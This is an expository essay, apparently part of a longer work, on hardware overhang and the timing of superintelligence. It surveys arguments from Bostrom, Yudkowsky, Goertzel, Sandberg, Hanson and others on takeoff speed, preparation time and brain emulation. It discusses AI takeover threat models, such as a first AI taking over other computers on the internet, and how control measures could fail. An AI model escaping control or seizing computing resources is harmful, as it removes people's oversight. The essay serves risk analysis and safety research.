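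A government that tried to slow chip development would hear that other countries will make the chips regardless. Bostrom noticed that scientists use this argument to oppose funding cuts in a risky field, but rarely to turn down increases. Self-interest is the obvious explanation. A more respectable one is that a country may expect others to develop a harmful technology whatever it does. If the technology benefits its inventors a little but harms everyone more, the country will suffer the harm anyway and may as well have the benefit. Chip-making countries are in much the same position, which is another reason to doubt that any of them would slow down alone.

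Bostrom accepted most of the premise. He conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. He compared this to pouring sand into a box. The sand piles up first where someone pours it, but eventually it fills the whole box. He argued that the objection still fails because research might stop, for instance after a catastrophe, and because it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then. Differential technological development, his principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, requires only that people can influence when technologies arrive and in what order.

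As in 2002, Bostrom thought there was a case for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could make nanotechnology safer. But he now stressed that this argument is about the order in which technologies arrive. If the risks from nature are small, it may not matter much whether superintelligence comes early or late, as long as it comes before other dangerous technologies. Faster hardware would therefore help only if it made superintelligence arrive before a dangerous technology that would otherwise have come first. He also mentioned an argument for the opposite order, that facing an easier challenge first might push countries to build the institutions they will need for a harder one. Nanotechnology would be an awkward choice for the easier challenge, because it could also produce much better computers.

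Bostrom divided existential risks into two kinds to compare earlier and later arrival dates for superintelligence. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition, as a soldier who keeps his head above a parapet is more likely to be shot the longer he stays there. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks. A step risk comes from making a transition, and hurrying does little to reduce it, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. If the takeoff is fast, superintelligence is probably a step risk, and the danger depends on how well people have prepared. Bostrom thought the state risks of his own time were low enough that an existential catastrophe would have been very unlikely during a decade of frozen technology. A ten-year delay would therefore add little risk and might allow a good deal of preparation.

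*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) builds on this distinction. In its model, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. Suppose the probability that AI would bring disaster is 10% today and 9% after another year of preparation. The chance of a safe transition rises from 90% to 91%, or by about 1.1%, so waiting is right unless the other risks exceed 1.1% a year. If preparation has already cut the danger to 3%, and another year would remove a tenth of that, the gain is only 0.3%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

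### Less time to prepare

Faster computers make AI easier to build and so bring it forward. Bostrom thought this was probably bad because it leaves less time to solve the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Researchers had only recently recognised the problem and had found most of their best ideas within the past decade or so, some while he was writing *Superintelligence*. He expected several more decades to bring great progress on it. He also hoped that war would continue to decline, that countries would cooperate more and that people would get better at thinking about remote risks, though he admitted this was an optimist's view. He considered these together to be strong reasons to prefer that superintelligence arrive later, and very strong reasons against it arriving extremely early.

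Bostrom tentatively favoured making people smarter, although smarter people would also build AI sooner. He reasoned that they would get through the preparation faster too, and that the control problem depended especially heavily on foresight and theory, while AI development relied more on experiment. Faster chips, by contrast, speed up experiments, so on his account they help people build AI much more than they help them control it.

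Bostrom listed less time to prepare and a larger overhang as separate harms of faster hardware, but they are partly alternatives. Faster chips bring advanced AI forward most when hardware is limiting progress, and they enlarge the overhang most when software is the limit. This strengthens his conclusion, because faster hardware does some harm in either case.

### Building AI without understanding it

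Hardware can also make up for poor software, so faster machines lower the skill needed to write the first self-improving AI. Bostrom expected faster hardware to encourage brute-force methods, such as genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate programs, discard the worst and vary the rest. Programmers can use these methods without knowing why the resulting program works. If such programs are less orderly than those people design from theory, they may be harder to control.

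Yudkowsky had set out this worry several years earlier, in a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that appeared in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. Engineers can promise that a bridge will carry thirty tons because they choose a design they understand. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would instead combine algorithms that happened to work, much as evolution accumulated mutations, until the result became intelligent. They would believe it was friendly without a detailed idea of what friendliness meant or what would produce it. He thought this mistaken belief was the deadly part, since researchers who knew they did not understand their AI could decide not to switch it on. He also thought more computing power would make it easier to combine poorly understood techniques, but saw no obvious way it would make an AI friendlier.

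Muehlhauser and Salamon explained in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) how cheap hardware could have this effect. Existing brute-force methods run faster on it, and where no such method exists, researchers have more reason to invent one. Cheap computing also lets them try many more variations of an algorithm.

The prediction about methods has held up well. Developers make today's leading models by training very large neural networks, and they understand the results much less well than an engineer understands a bridge. The prediction about danger is harder to check, because nobody has built an equally capable AI from theory to compare with today's models. Researchers might not have built one even if hardware had improved more slowly. They would have had more time at each level of computing power, but they could have spent it either on theory or on getting more out of the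 same brute-force methods.

### A faster takeoff and smaller projects

Bostrom expected faster hardware to enlarge the overhang, because programmers would spend fewer hours exploiting each generation of computers. He thought the resulting takeoff would be more dangerous because people would have less opportunity to correct mistakes while it was happening, and because limiting an AI's access to computers would be less effective if it needed to take over fewer of them.

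But a faster takeoff makes a singleton more likely. A singleton is a single decision-making body at the highest level in the world that can prevent rivals. A project that finishes its takeoff before any other starts could become one, or its AI could. Bostrom counted this in favour of speed because a singleton could prevent wars and arms races among the powers that would otherwise exist after the transition.

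He gave no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows how this could reverse the verdict. Suppose a slow takeoff carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, followed by a 10% risk of a catastrophic war between rival AI powers. Humanity then has an 81% chance of avoiding both. If a fast takeoff raises the first risk to 15% but cuts the second to 2%, that chance rises to 83%. The comparison assumes that the singleton governs tolerably. If a fast takeoff also raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by a few percentage points, the slow takeoff would again be better.

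An overhang also helps small projects, because large ones lose part of their advantage when everyone can afford plenty of computing. Bostrom thought this could increase the danger if large projects are more likely to solve the control problem and to have acceptable aims. He allowed an exception if the control problem is extremely hard and a project's size is a poor predictor of its ability. A small project might then have a better chance of being extraordinarily competent, because small projects vary more in competence.

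That exception seems weak, because the freakishly competent project would also have to finish first. In a model of an AI race later in the same chapter, adding teams lowers each team's chance of winning, which gives it more reason to neglect safety and makes the winner's AI more dangerous. However, cheaper computing has not yet given small projects much opportunity to compete. Training a leading model still takes more hardware than most organisations can buy, so in this respect large developers have kept the advantage that Bostrom expected an overhang to reduce.

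### The verdict and its exceptions

Faster hardware had also done some good. Cheap personal computers made the internet possible, and Bostrom said that without the internet he might not have written the book and his readers might not have found it. But he thought computers were already good enough for many uses that help people communicate and deliberate. He said better translation, better search, phones for everyone and virtual meeting places might still need better hardware.

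Bostrom concluded that faster hardware is undesirable on the impersonal view unless other existential risks, or the dangers of rivalry after the transition, turn out to be extremely large. He did not propose slowing it. He doubted that anybody had much influence over progress in chips, because commercial interest in them is so strong, and he advised people to work on other things. He still thought it useful to know whether a change would be good or bad, since someone might later find a way to bring it about or discover that it goes along with something easier to change.

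The person-affecting view gives a different answer because nearly everyone now alive will die within a century without superintelligence. A superintelligence that people could control might keep them alive and healthy indefinitely, so each year of delay means more deaths that it might have prevented. Bostrom illustrated this with a world in which 1% of people die each year and superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction. If people wait a year, 99% of them are still alive and 80% of those can expect to survive the transition, or 79.2% of the original population. Going ahead at once with a 20.8% risk, which Bostrom rounded to 21%, would give the same expected survival. On the same figures, getting superintelligence five years sooner would justify a risk of about 24%.

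Faster hardware brings that benefit only if it makes AI arrive sooner. If the software will take thirty years however fast chips become, people now alive gain no years from faster chips and face a more abrupt takeoff, though they might enjoy cheaper computers in the meantime. The person-affecting case for faster hardware is therefore fairly good if hardware is the limit, but poor if software is. Bostrom did not draw this distinction in this passage.

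Grace qualified the case in another way in *Superintelligence 27*. Once people have a reasonable chance of living very long lives by other means, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe, so even those who care only about the present population should become cautious again.

Bostrom also described how people could postpone superintelligence forever, even if everyone agreed that it should arrive at some point. Most deaths occur among the old and the frail, so the typical person's risk of dying in the next year is well below 1%. In the year before superintelligence was due, most people would therefore vote to wait another year if this cut the risk from it by one percentage point. The next year's population could do the same, and so on. He thought that in practice rivalry and poor foresight would probably prevent an endless pause.

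### The Great Filter and the value of more computers

Grace also reported two objections from Kenzi Amodei, whom she had interviewed about the chapter. One is to Bostrom's belief that waiting is fairly safe. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation that spread through space. At least one step between a star and such a civilisation must therefore be extraordinarily hard, an obstacle usually called the Great Filter. It may lie in the past, for instance in the origin of life. If it lies ahead, something destroys or permanently holds back nearly every civilisation that reaches humanity's stage.

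Amodei argued that the kind of AI Bostrom feared is unlikely to be the filter, because an AI that killed its makers and then colonised space would be as visible as its makers would have been. Some ways of reasoning from one's own existence also suggest that the filter is probably still to come. If so, the greater danger comes from other risks, especially those that arrive before AI and perhaps some nobody has thought of. People would then have more reason to hurry towards a superintelligence that could protect them.

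How far to trust this argument depends first on the reasoning that places the filter in the future. That reasoning gives extra weight to theories on which more observers exist in a situation like ours, and Bostrom noted elsewhere in the book that philosophers dispute such a rule. Readers raised other doubts in the discussion under *Superintelligence 27*. One was that an AI might destroy a civilisation and then have no interest in expanding. One reader also thought the known risks, even combined, were too small to stop almost every civilisation, and took this as evidence that the filter is behind us.

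Even if the filter lies ahead, faster hardware may not be a good response. If hurrying towards AI were enough to get a civilisation past the filter, some civilisation should have hurried, survived and become visible. Amodei also inferred that AI is harder to build than people think. If so, the ideas needed for the software will take longer to find, and faster chips will mostly add to the surplus of hardware. Her objection weakens Bostrom's claim that a decade's delay does little harm, but it is a better argument for reducing other dangers directly than for speeding up computers.

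Her second objection is to the claim that existing computers are good enough. People could have said the same about machines in the 1800s and about computing power in the 1960s, and they would have been wrong both times. When a trend has kept producing benefits that nobody predicted, there is little reason to think it has just stopped.

This is a fair criticism, and later events support it. Computers now translate far better than they did in 2014, largely because of neural networks that take a lot of computing to train. But the same chips and methods also brought more capable AI closer, which was Bostrom's worry. His argument needs only the weaker claim that even faster chips would reduce existential risk less through their benefits than they would raise it by making AI arrive earlier and more abruptly.

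Grace added a short warning about brittle arguments, since the chapter relies on many detailed lines of reasoning. A long argument is most fragile when every step has to be right. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, there is only a 17% chance that all five are correct. Bostrom's points about hardware are mostly separate considerations, so they don't all have to be right. If five equally important ones each have a 70% chance of pointing the way he thought, there is an 84% chance that most of them do.

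Bostrom's arguments are not fully independent, though, because those about preparation time, brute force and takeoff speed all assume that people must solve the control problem by careful work in advance. If that is wrong, several of them weaken together. Bostrom also did not say how much weight each argument should get, and he warned in the preface that he had probably missed considerations important enough to overturn some or all of his conclusions. His verdict is best read as a moderate preference for slower hardware, too uncertain to justify a costly policy by itself.

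### Bostrom's later writing on timing

Bostrom returned to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), this time only from the person-affecting perspective. Replying to calls for a ban on superintelligence, he compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day. If people now have forty years left on average and would have 1,400 with superintelligence, launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%.

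That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then let people wait while safety research reduced the risk. The best waiting time, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if that is negative. Here *p* is the initial risk that a launch kills everyone, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The formula gives these waiting times:

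| Initial risk | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 14 years | 7.1 years |

The model doesn't include hardware, but its table suggests how a growing surplus of chips would affect the decision to wait. Suppose safety work alone would cut the risk by 10% a year, but accumulating chips would make the eventual takeoff dangerous enough to cancel about half of that reduction. With an initial risk of 50%, people should still wait about nine years, but they would then launch at a risk of 32% instead of 19%. With an initial risk of 20%, waiting would no longer be worthwhile. On this view, an overhang is a reason to accept more risk or launch sooner, because waiting reduces the risk more slowly.

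Bostrom discussed overhangs when he listed the ways a pause could go wrong. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while AI development is stopped, progress could be explosive once the pause ends, and riskier than a steady advance. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until ordinary consumer hardware could run a superintelligence, and nobody could then govern it. This fits his earlier view, in 2014, that a large overhang is dangerous, although he was then worried about chips improving too fast rather than AI development stopping while they improved.

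Bostrom's practical advice was "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should reach the capability for superintelligence quickly and be prepared to pause before using it at full scale. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to speed up the first stage and then pause for months or a few years. Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper as saying that a pause might make sense at the very end but would be risky. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, called the position AI accelerationism and said he found it abhorrent in present circumstances.

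In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom did not withdraw his 2014 verdict on hardware. He left out the impersonal perspective, on which that verdict rests, and did not say whether chips should improve faster. He mentioned export limits on chips and taxes on data centres as policies that would probably slow AI, but he neither endorsed nor rejected them, and wrote that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the forum version, he explained that he had planned an impersonal analysis too, but had set it aside for later work that might never get done. His emphasis has clearly moved towards people now alive, but he had already said in 2014 that their interests favour speed.

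A later change in Bostrom's views weakens his earlier case against faster hardware. In 2014 he believed that experiments would contribute little to solving the control problem, so the years before superintelligence were especially valuable. In 2026 he expected a burst of rapid safety progress once researchers could study the finished system and use it in their work. If that is right, losing a few years before the system is built does less harm, and the ability to pause once it is built becomes more important.

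Surplus hardware would make that pause harder to keep. A developer with a working system and idle chips could run it at full scale within days, so pausing would mean holding back while rivals caught up. Bostrom estimated that whoever currently leads is a few months ahead. A developer that still had to buy or build most of its hardware would have to wait for part of the pause anyway.

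## Finding AI software sooner and the loss of preparation time

If researchers found the software for human-level AI sooner, there would be less surplus hardware to run it on, but people would have had fewer years to work out how to make it safe. Slower hardware progress would also shrink the surplus, but it would not bring the software forward, so no preparation time would be lost. Bostrom leaned towards slower hardware progress but doubted that anyone had much influence over it. AI researchers, by contrast, can at least try to work faster.

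People on both sides wanted more time, but at different stages. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg hoped that if AI arrived early, while it was still short of hardware, people would have "more time to try" to make it docile. Yudkowsky wished for more time before anybody built such an AI.

### What ten years of preparation would buy

In the earlier example, a fixed budget runs a thousand copies at once if researchers find the software in year 30, but only ten at first if they find it in year 20. Hurrying gives up ten years of preparation without AI and gains some years in which AI exists but is scarce. How many years it gains depends on how fast the AI becomes cheaper to run:

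| Fall in the cost of running the AI | Time from ten copies to a thousand | To break even, a year with scarce AI must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every five years (Moore's law alone) | 10 years | 1 year of preparation |
| Thirteenfold a year | 1.8 years | 5.6 years of preparation |
| 900-fold a year | 8 months | 15 years of preparation |

In the first row, finding the software sooner replaces ten years of preparing for AI with ten years of living with a little of it, and the budget pays for a thousand copies in year 30 either way. The other two rows use Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate of recent savings and the top of its wider range. At those rates, the slow period is short.

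*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats it as a separate premise that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it. A slow takeoff might be safer, and might be more likely if AI comes soon, but hurrying makes sense only if the time during the takeoff is worth enough more to make up for the preparation time lost.

Preparation time with a working system could well be worth more than time without one. Researchers who have the system can test whether a safety method works instead of guessing what the system will be like. Some of the work may also be impossible until then. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered a case in which developers can build part of the control mechanism only once the rest of the AI is highly developed. He supposed, as an example, that building this part would take six months.

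A long, slow takeoff may still be worth less than its length suggests. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a summary of his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom expects safety progress to surge once a capable system exists, then quickly run into diminishing returns. If so, ten years with scarce AI may be only slightly better than two, and a developer who can pause for six months might get much of the benefit without a slow takeoff.

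Finding the software sooner also achieves little if the hardware surplus is already large. Suppose the budget could run a thousand copies today, as Yudkowsky's guess about desktop computers would allow. The same budget could run 100,000 copies in ten years and ten million in twenty. If the software were found in ten years instead of twenty, a takeoff with 100,000 copies would still be far from gentle, and people would have ten fewer years to prepare.

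### Starting while the tools are slow

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) made the clearest early case for hurrying. They drew on their work on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The last of their nine recommendations was to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later".

They argued that the same ideas would produce results more slowly in 2012 than in 2022, and more slowly in 2022 than in 2032, because computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving. Slow development would give people time to revise their designs and their ethical theories after each advance. They thought that in 2012 there was no danger of practical work towards human-level AGI getting ahead of work on its ethics.

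Goertzel and Pitt worried about a slightly different surplus from Shulman and Sandberg's, and did not use the word "overhang". Shulman and Sandberg were concerned with how many copies of a finished AI people could run, while Goertzel and Pitt were mainly concerned with how fast a team could turn a set of ideas into a finished AI, which depends on programming tools as well as chips. Goertzel and Pitt feared that if serious work started late, people who cared little about ethics could rush ahead by brute force.

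They saw few other ways to keep development slow. They did not expect governments to ban AGI research, because ordinary AI products were too useful, nobody could draw a clear line between those products and early AGI, and any country that imposed a ban would fall behind the others. They also considered an "AGI Nanny", a roughly human-level AI that would police the world and forcibly prevent anything more advanced until people understood AGI well enough. They saw no reason in principle that this could not succeed, but they did not know how such a system could come to power ethically, and building one would require great advances in AGI.

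Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would treat people well. A proof would need a formal definition of good treatment, and perhaps a formal description of the physical world. They preferred to have human teachers raise an AGI in stages, so that it would learn to share with its peers before it learned abstract principles of justice. They planned to start with characters in a game world, taught by the players. If safety work is mostly this kind of teaching, people can do little of it before they have a system to teach.

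Starting early does not guarantee finishing early, which weakens the argument. The team on a thirty-year project begun in 2012 would still do the last and most dangerous part of the work on the hardware of 2042. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that they needed AGI to advance quickly compared with hardware and programming tools, and that this would be hard because the tools received far more money. Early success can also speed up hardware progress. In the 2020s, companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres because they were impressed by AI.

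### Research that has to happen in order

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) described the future as a race between Friendly AI (FAI), which acts for people's benefit, and unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky thought the most likely way to lose was running out of time to make a long series of discoveries, above all a theory of how an AI could keep its goals while it rewrites itself. Each discovery would depend on earlier ones, so adding researchers would help only a little. People building unfriendly AI could more easily combine many pieces that different teams had developed at the same time, and they would probably also gain more from raw computing power.

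Some invented numbers show how this could determine which kind of AI arrives first. Suppose both kinds of research would take 30 years with today's researchers, and a richer world pays for four times as many researchers in each field. If this makes the work on unfriendly AI go 2.3 times as fast and the work on Friendly AI only 1.3 times as fast, unfriendly AI would arrive in 13 years, while Friendly AI would take 23.

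Yudkowsky therefore preferred worlds where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to worlds where it was due in 2035, and he suspected that slow economic growth was good news. He did not recommend trying to slow the economy, because he expected such attempts to have very little effect and thought they could be risky. On his assumptions, speeding up AI software directly would look even worse than faster economic growth, because growth at least funds some extra safety research.

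His argument for later AI does not depend on an overhang, but a reader raised the subject in the comments on the post. The reader suggested that if Charles Babbage had built his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, programming and work on Friendly AI would have started much earlier, and there would be no surplus of hardware to worry about. This would avoid the trade-off between finding AI software sooner and losing preparation time, because people would have had far longer to think about both AI and safety before computers became powerful.

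Yudkowsky's contrast between the two kinds of research is hard to reconcile with the 2010 overhang argument. Sandberg expected a hardware surplus because he thought AI research was a chain of discoveries that extra people could do little to speed up. If he was right, AI software is about as hard to speed up as safety research. But if people can assemble an AI from many separate pieces and a lot of computing power, they should need less time once hardware is cheap, which makes a large surplus less likely. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's contrast can still expect a large surplus if, as Yudkowsky suspected, computers were already more than powerful enough.

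Another reader doubted that safety research was so hard to divide. The reader argued that institutions such as peer review already help many people work on problems that seem to need solving in order, so extra work on Friendly AI might be only slightly less effective than it would otherwise seem.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, also commenting on Yudkowsky's post, objected that the argument depended on too many things being true at once. He gave each of its claims at most a 50% chance of being true, and less than a 1% chance that all of them were. Even if they were all true, he guessed that a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only about 0.002% worse. Multiplied by the 1% chance, the expected harm was about 0.00002%, and he thought the benefit from a lower risk of war was probably several orders of magnitude larger.

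Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable if someone splits it into enough steps. He gave his own odds:

- between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 that the far future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI;
- between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that Friendly AI contains more work that has to happen in order;
- at least 10 to 1 that, if the first claim is true, economic growth affects the far future mainly through its effect on AI.

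Multiplying these gives roughly 50 to 66%, compared with Christiano's 1%. Neither had much evidence for any of the figures. Yudkowsky also did not think a later date would make anyone safe. He said even eighty years would not make him relax, since nobody knew how long the chain of discoveries was.

Christiano also argued that speeding up everything by the same amount makes no difference, so the effect of growth depends on which things speed up less than the rest. He expected growth to speed up what people are trying to do, such as science, education and better government, more than it sped up wars and accidents, and not to speed up ageing at all. Yudkowsky asked which of these improvements would save the world faster than computer science destroyed it. They did not settle the question, partly because they disagreed about how likely a takeoff within a single project was.

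This way of thinking favours economic growth more than it favours faster AI software. If only AI software speeds up, governments still take as long to pass a law and safety researchers still take as long to finish a proof, but both have fewer years to do it. Earlier AI would have to make up for the lost time by giving people a slower takeoff or better systems to study.

### What people would do with the extra years

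Losing a decade of preparation time does more harm if people would have used it well. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when work on existential risk does the most good. His answer helps to estimate that harm, though he did not discuss overhangs or say whether AI should come sooner.

Ord argued that people see problems less clearly the further off they are. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of one kind of AI may learn that another kind, or another risk, mattered more. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, when people could see the problem better. This is a reason to value the years when AI exists but is still scarce.

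He also gave reasons to do some work early. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later, and it is better to find out early that a movement is heading in the wrong direction. He was least sure about a third reason, that some work requires a long chain of discoveries. The examples he knew from business needed a head start of a couple of years at most. If safety research is similar, Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting later AI is much weaker, though a new theory of self-improving minds may take much longer than a business project.

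If safety research is growing, shortening the preparation time can remove a larger share of the total work than of the time. If the amount of research rises by 10% a year, twenty years produce only about 35% as much work as thirty years, because the most work is done in the final years. With no growth, the figure would be 67%. This calculation leaves out Ord's point that later work is also better aimed, and it assumes a constant growth rate, whereas Ord expected growth of this kind to level off eventually.

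These calculations also assume that AI safety research grows independently of AI progress. Bostrom wrote in 2016 that AI safety was probably growing faster than AI research as a whole. If something other than AI progress was driving that growth, he thought slower AI might be better, because safety would have time to reach a larger share of the total. Goertzel and Pitt expected AI progress to drive it, and thought money for AGI ethics would follow once AGI research produced more exciting results. If they were right, earlier AI would also bring forward much of the safety research, and losing a decade of preparation would mean losing less of that research than the calculations suggest.

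### Speeding up AI by sharing it

In a 2016 paper, Bostrom examined a practical way for developers to speed up AI software, which is to publish their code and ideas. He approached the question of whether faster AI is good much as he had in *Superintelligence*, weighing the benefit to people now alive and the chance of preventing other catastrophes against the shorter time to prepare. Neither benefit depends on an overhang.

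He called the result uncertain on the impersonal view, but did not think this mattered much to the case for openness, because a little more openness would have at most a modest effect on how fast AI develops.

Bostrom mentioned an overhang because it could help a small group take control of the future. Secret development favours large groups, because each group has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, whereas open development lets a small group add the last idea to everybody else's. In Bostrom's simple model, each researcher has some chance of finding each idea. If that chance is 1% over the whole project, a team of ten is about ten times as likely as one person to find a single missing idea, but about 80,000 times as likely to find all five if five are missing. If hardware is plentiful, whoever finds the last idea can use it at once. Sharing ideas could therefore produce the software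 sooner and shrink the hardware surplus, but also make it more likely that a few people control the surplus that remains.

Openness would also make the race closer, and Bostrom considered this more important than its effect on speed. A developer who needs six months to finish the safety work can take that time only if it leads by at least six months. A developer also needs a lead if safety makes its AI less efficient, as in Bostrom's example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

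Surplus hardware could help in that case. A developer with enough computing power for a thousand unsafe copies of an AI could run ten safe copies at full speed, while a developer with enough for only one unsafe copy could run one safe copy at a hundredth of that speed. But rivals with the same surplus could run a thousand unsafe copies, so it would help only a developer with a long lead or an agreement with its rivals.

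### The growing surplus as a warning

Most people who pointed out that the hardware surplus grows every year did not conclude that anybody should hurry. Wood (2011) reports in *Future technology* that Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, described this growth at a London discussion of a film about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Tallinn said that hardware keeps improving with every year the AI algorithm remains unsolved, so the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed and could take over other computers on the internet.

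Tallinn used this as one of three reasons to think AI might arrive too abruptly for people to merge with it. Wood concluded that even a 5% risk of a hard takeoff within twenty years would deserve serious thought. Neither suggested finding the algorithm sooner. On Tallinn's premise, the hardware surplus will be larger if the algorithm is discovered later, but someone who thinks safety research has barely begun can accept this and still want a later discovery.

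*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument for hurrying. It calls racing ahead "suicidal" because people are too far from knowing how to make such an AI safe. It argues that starting with fewer copies does little good if nobody can control even a few.

Other writers disagree about whether earlier AI would bring a slower takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* considers it plausible that the hardware overhang is smaller now than it will be later. New computing technology, a sudden rise in investment or a ban on large training runs could enlarge it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* instead expects a slower takeoff if AI research is fully automated only in 2045 than if that happens sooner. By then, society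 would probably have lived with AI for some time and would have had twenty more years to prepare. If that is right, waiting gives people more time both before and during the takeoff, so the overhang is not a reason to speed up AI.

The case for hurrying reappeared in 2023, this time from a leading developer instead of a small open-source project. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that many people there thought an early AI with a slow takeoff would be safest, partly because there would be less of a "compute overhang". He added that an early arrival seemed to make coordination easier.

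## Which brain emulation technology arrives last

Sandberg hoped to bring brain emulation forward, but he recognised that it could arrive late if the neuroscience stalled. Emulation depends on three technologies, and the size of the hardware surplus depends on which of them is ready last.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) called the three technologies scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning means preserving a brain, slicing it thinly and imaging the slices in enough detail to show the synapses, the connections between neurons. Translation turns the images into a working model. This requires software that can trace each neuron from slice to slice, and enough knowledge of neuroscience to tell from a synapse's appearance how it behaves. Simulation means running the model, which takes a great deal of computing power.

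Nobody can run a brain emulation until scanning, neuroscience and computing hardware are all ready. If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, surplus hardware builds up in the meantime, just as it does when AI software arrives late.

### How much warning people would get

If computing power is the last to arrive, people should see human emulation coming, because smaller brains need less hardware and researchers could afford to emulate animals years earlier. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a person, and Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a mouse emulation would be affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one, a cat emulation 6 to 10 years before, and a macaque emulation 3 to 5 years before. The longer times assume slower progress in computing, so faster progress would shorten the warning as well as enlarge any later hardware surplus.

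Money could also shorten the time between emulating a mouse and emulating a human. If a million dollars' worth of hardware can run a mouse emulation, a government with a billion dollars can run a human one at once, provided someone has already scanned a human brain and knows how to model it. Sandberg and Bostrom expected major investors to become interested once the field looked promising, and thought extra money could scale up computing or scanning fairly easily. But a human emulation achieved this way would still cost a billion dollars to run, so there would be no surplus hardware.

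Extra funding speeds up neuroscience less, and a breakthrough could come suddenly. A model built from simple neurons needs much less computing power than one that tracks proteins inside each cell, but its builders have to know which details they can leave out. A late discovery about how neurons work could therefore come when hardware is already cheap and show that an emulation needs less of it than people thought.

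In *Bad Emulation Advance*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson ranked the three possibilities for which brain emulation technology would arrive last. He was responding to IBM's simulation of a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, more than a cat has. The machine took 500 seconds to simulate five seconds of brain activity. DARPA, the American military's research agency, was also spending at least $40 million on a chip that would imitate a mammal's brain.

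Hanson thought this was important but bad news, because he wanted computing power to be ready last. Computing power improves steadily, and many competing firms produce it. If it came last, the first emulations would be expensive and would take over jobs slowly as their costs fell. Scanning was his second choice for the last technology to arrive. It also improves fairly gradually, but the industry was small enough for a surprise investment to change its pace. One successful scan could produce billions or even trillions of copies. By the time anyone had scanned a hundredth person, copies of the first few might already fill most of the jobs.

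Hanson least wanted the modelling of brain cells to come last, because a sudden insight could then make emulation possible with little warning. He feared large inequalities in economic and military power among the competing teams, and between the owners of emulations and the workers whom emulations displaced. He complained that DARPA was funding "exactly the wrong research" by paying for computing hardware. In his debate with Shulman and Yudkowsky, he had doubted that one team could pull far ahead, but here he accepted that a sudden transition was possible and that the order in which the technologies arrived could cause it.

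A reader of the post asked why anyone who could model brain cells well would need scanning, since they could grow an artificial baby instead. But good models of each type of neuron do not specify how billions of neurons connect. A newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure, which researchers would have to work out for themselves without a scan.

Bostrom made the point about warning in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, all three technologies seemed attainable through steady progress by very roughly the middle of the century, and their order would affect how much warning people got. In the discussion below the summary, one participant suggested that emulation was unusually likely to produce a jump because people would be "stealing" a finished technology instead of designing it. A thief gains nothing from better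 lock-picking tools until the lock opens. Another participant replied that partial knowledge of the brain could be useful before then, for example by reducing the cost of emulation or suggesting principles for AI. If so, the jump would be smaller, though researchers might also build brain-inspired AI before anyone completed an emulation.

### The dates in the 2008 Roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom did not know how much detail an emulation would need, so they listed eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics. Most participants at a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007 expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time. Their slower forecast extended the trend for ordinary computers, whose processing per dollar grew tenfold every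 6.4 years, and their faster one extended the trend for supercomputers, which took 3.7 years.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year, slower forecast | Year, faster forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: neurons as simple units that fire | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5: electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
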